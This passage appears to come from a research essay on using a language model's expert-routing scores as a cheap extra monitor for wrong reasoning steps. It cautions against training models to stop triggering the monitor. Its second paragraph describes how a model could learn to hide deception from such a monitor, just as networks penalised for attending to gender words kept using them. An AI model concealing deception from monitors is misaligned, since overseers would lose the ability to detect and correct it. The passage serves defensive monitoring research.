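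Routing may not be the best such signal. In *RouteVerify*, probes on hidden states recognized wrong steps slightly better than probes on the router's scores, which is unsurprising because a linear router can't add information to the hidden state. The advantage of routing is that the model computes it anyway and, as Fayyaz and colleagues note, recording it adds almost no overhead. It makes sense as an extra alarm, provided that no other check is skipped because the alarm didn't go off.

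Developers should also avoid training a model to stop setting off a routing monitor. When Pruthi and colleagues penalized networks for attending to gender words, the networks kept using those words while giving them almost no attention. A model might learn to hide deception from the monitor in the same way.
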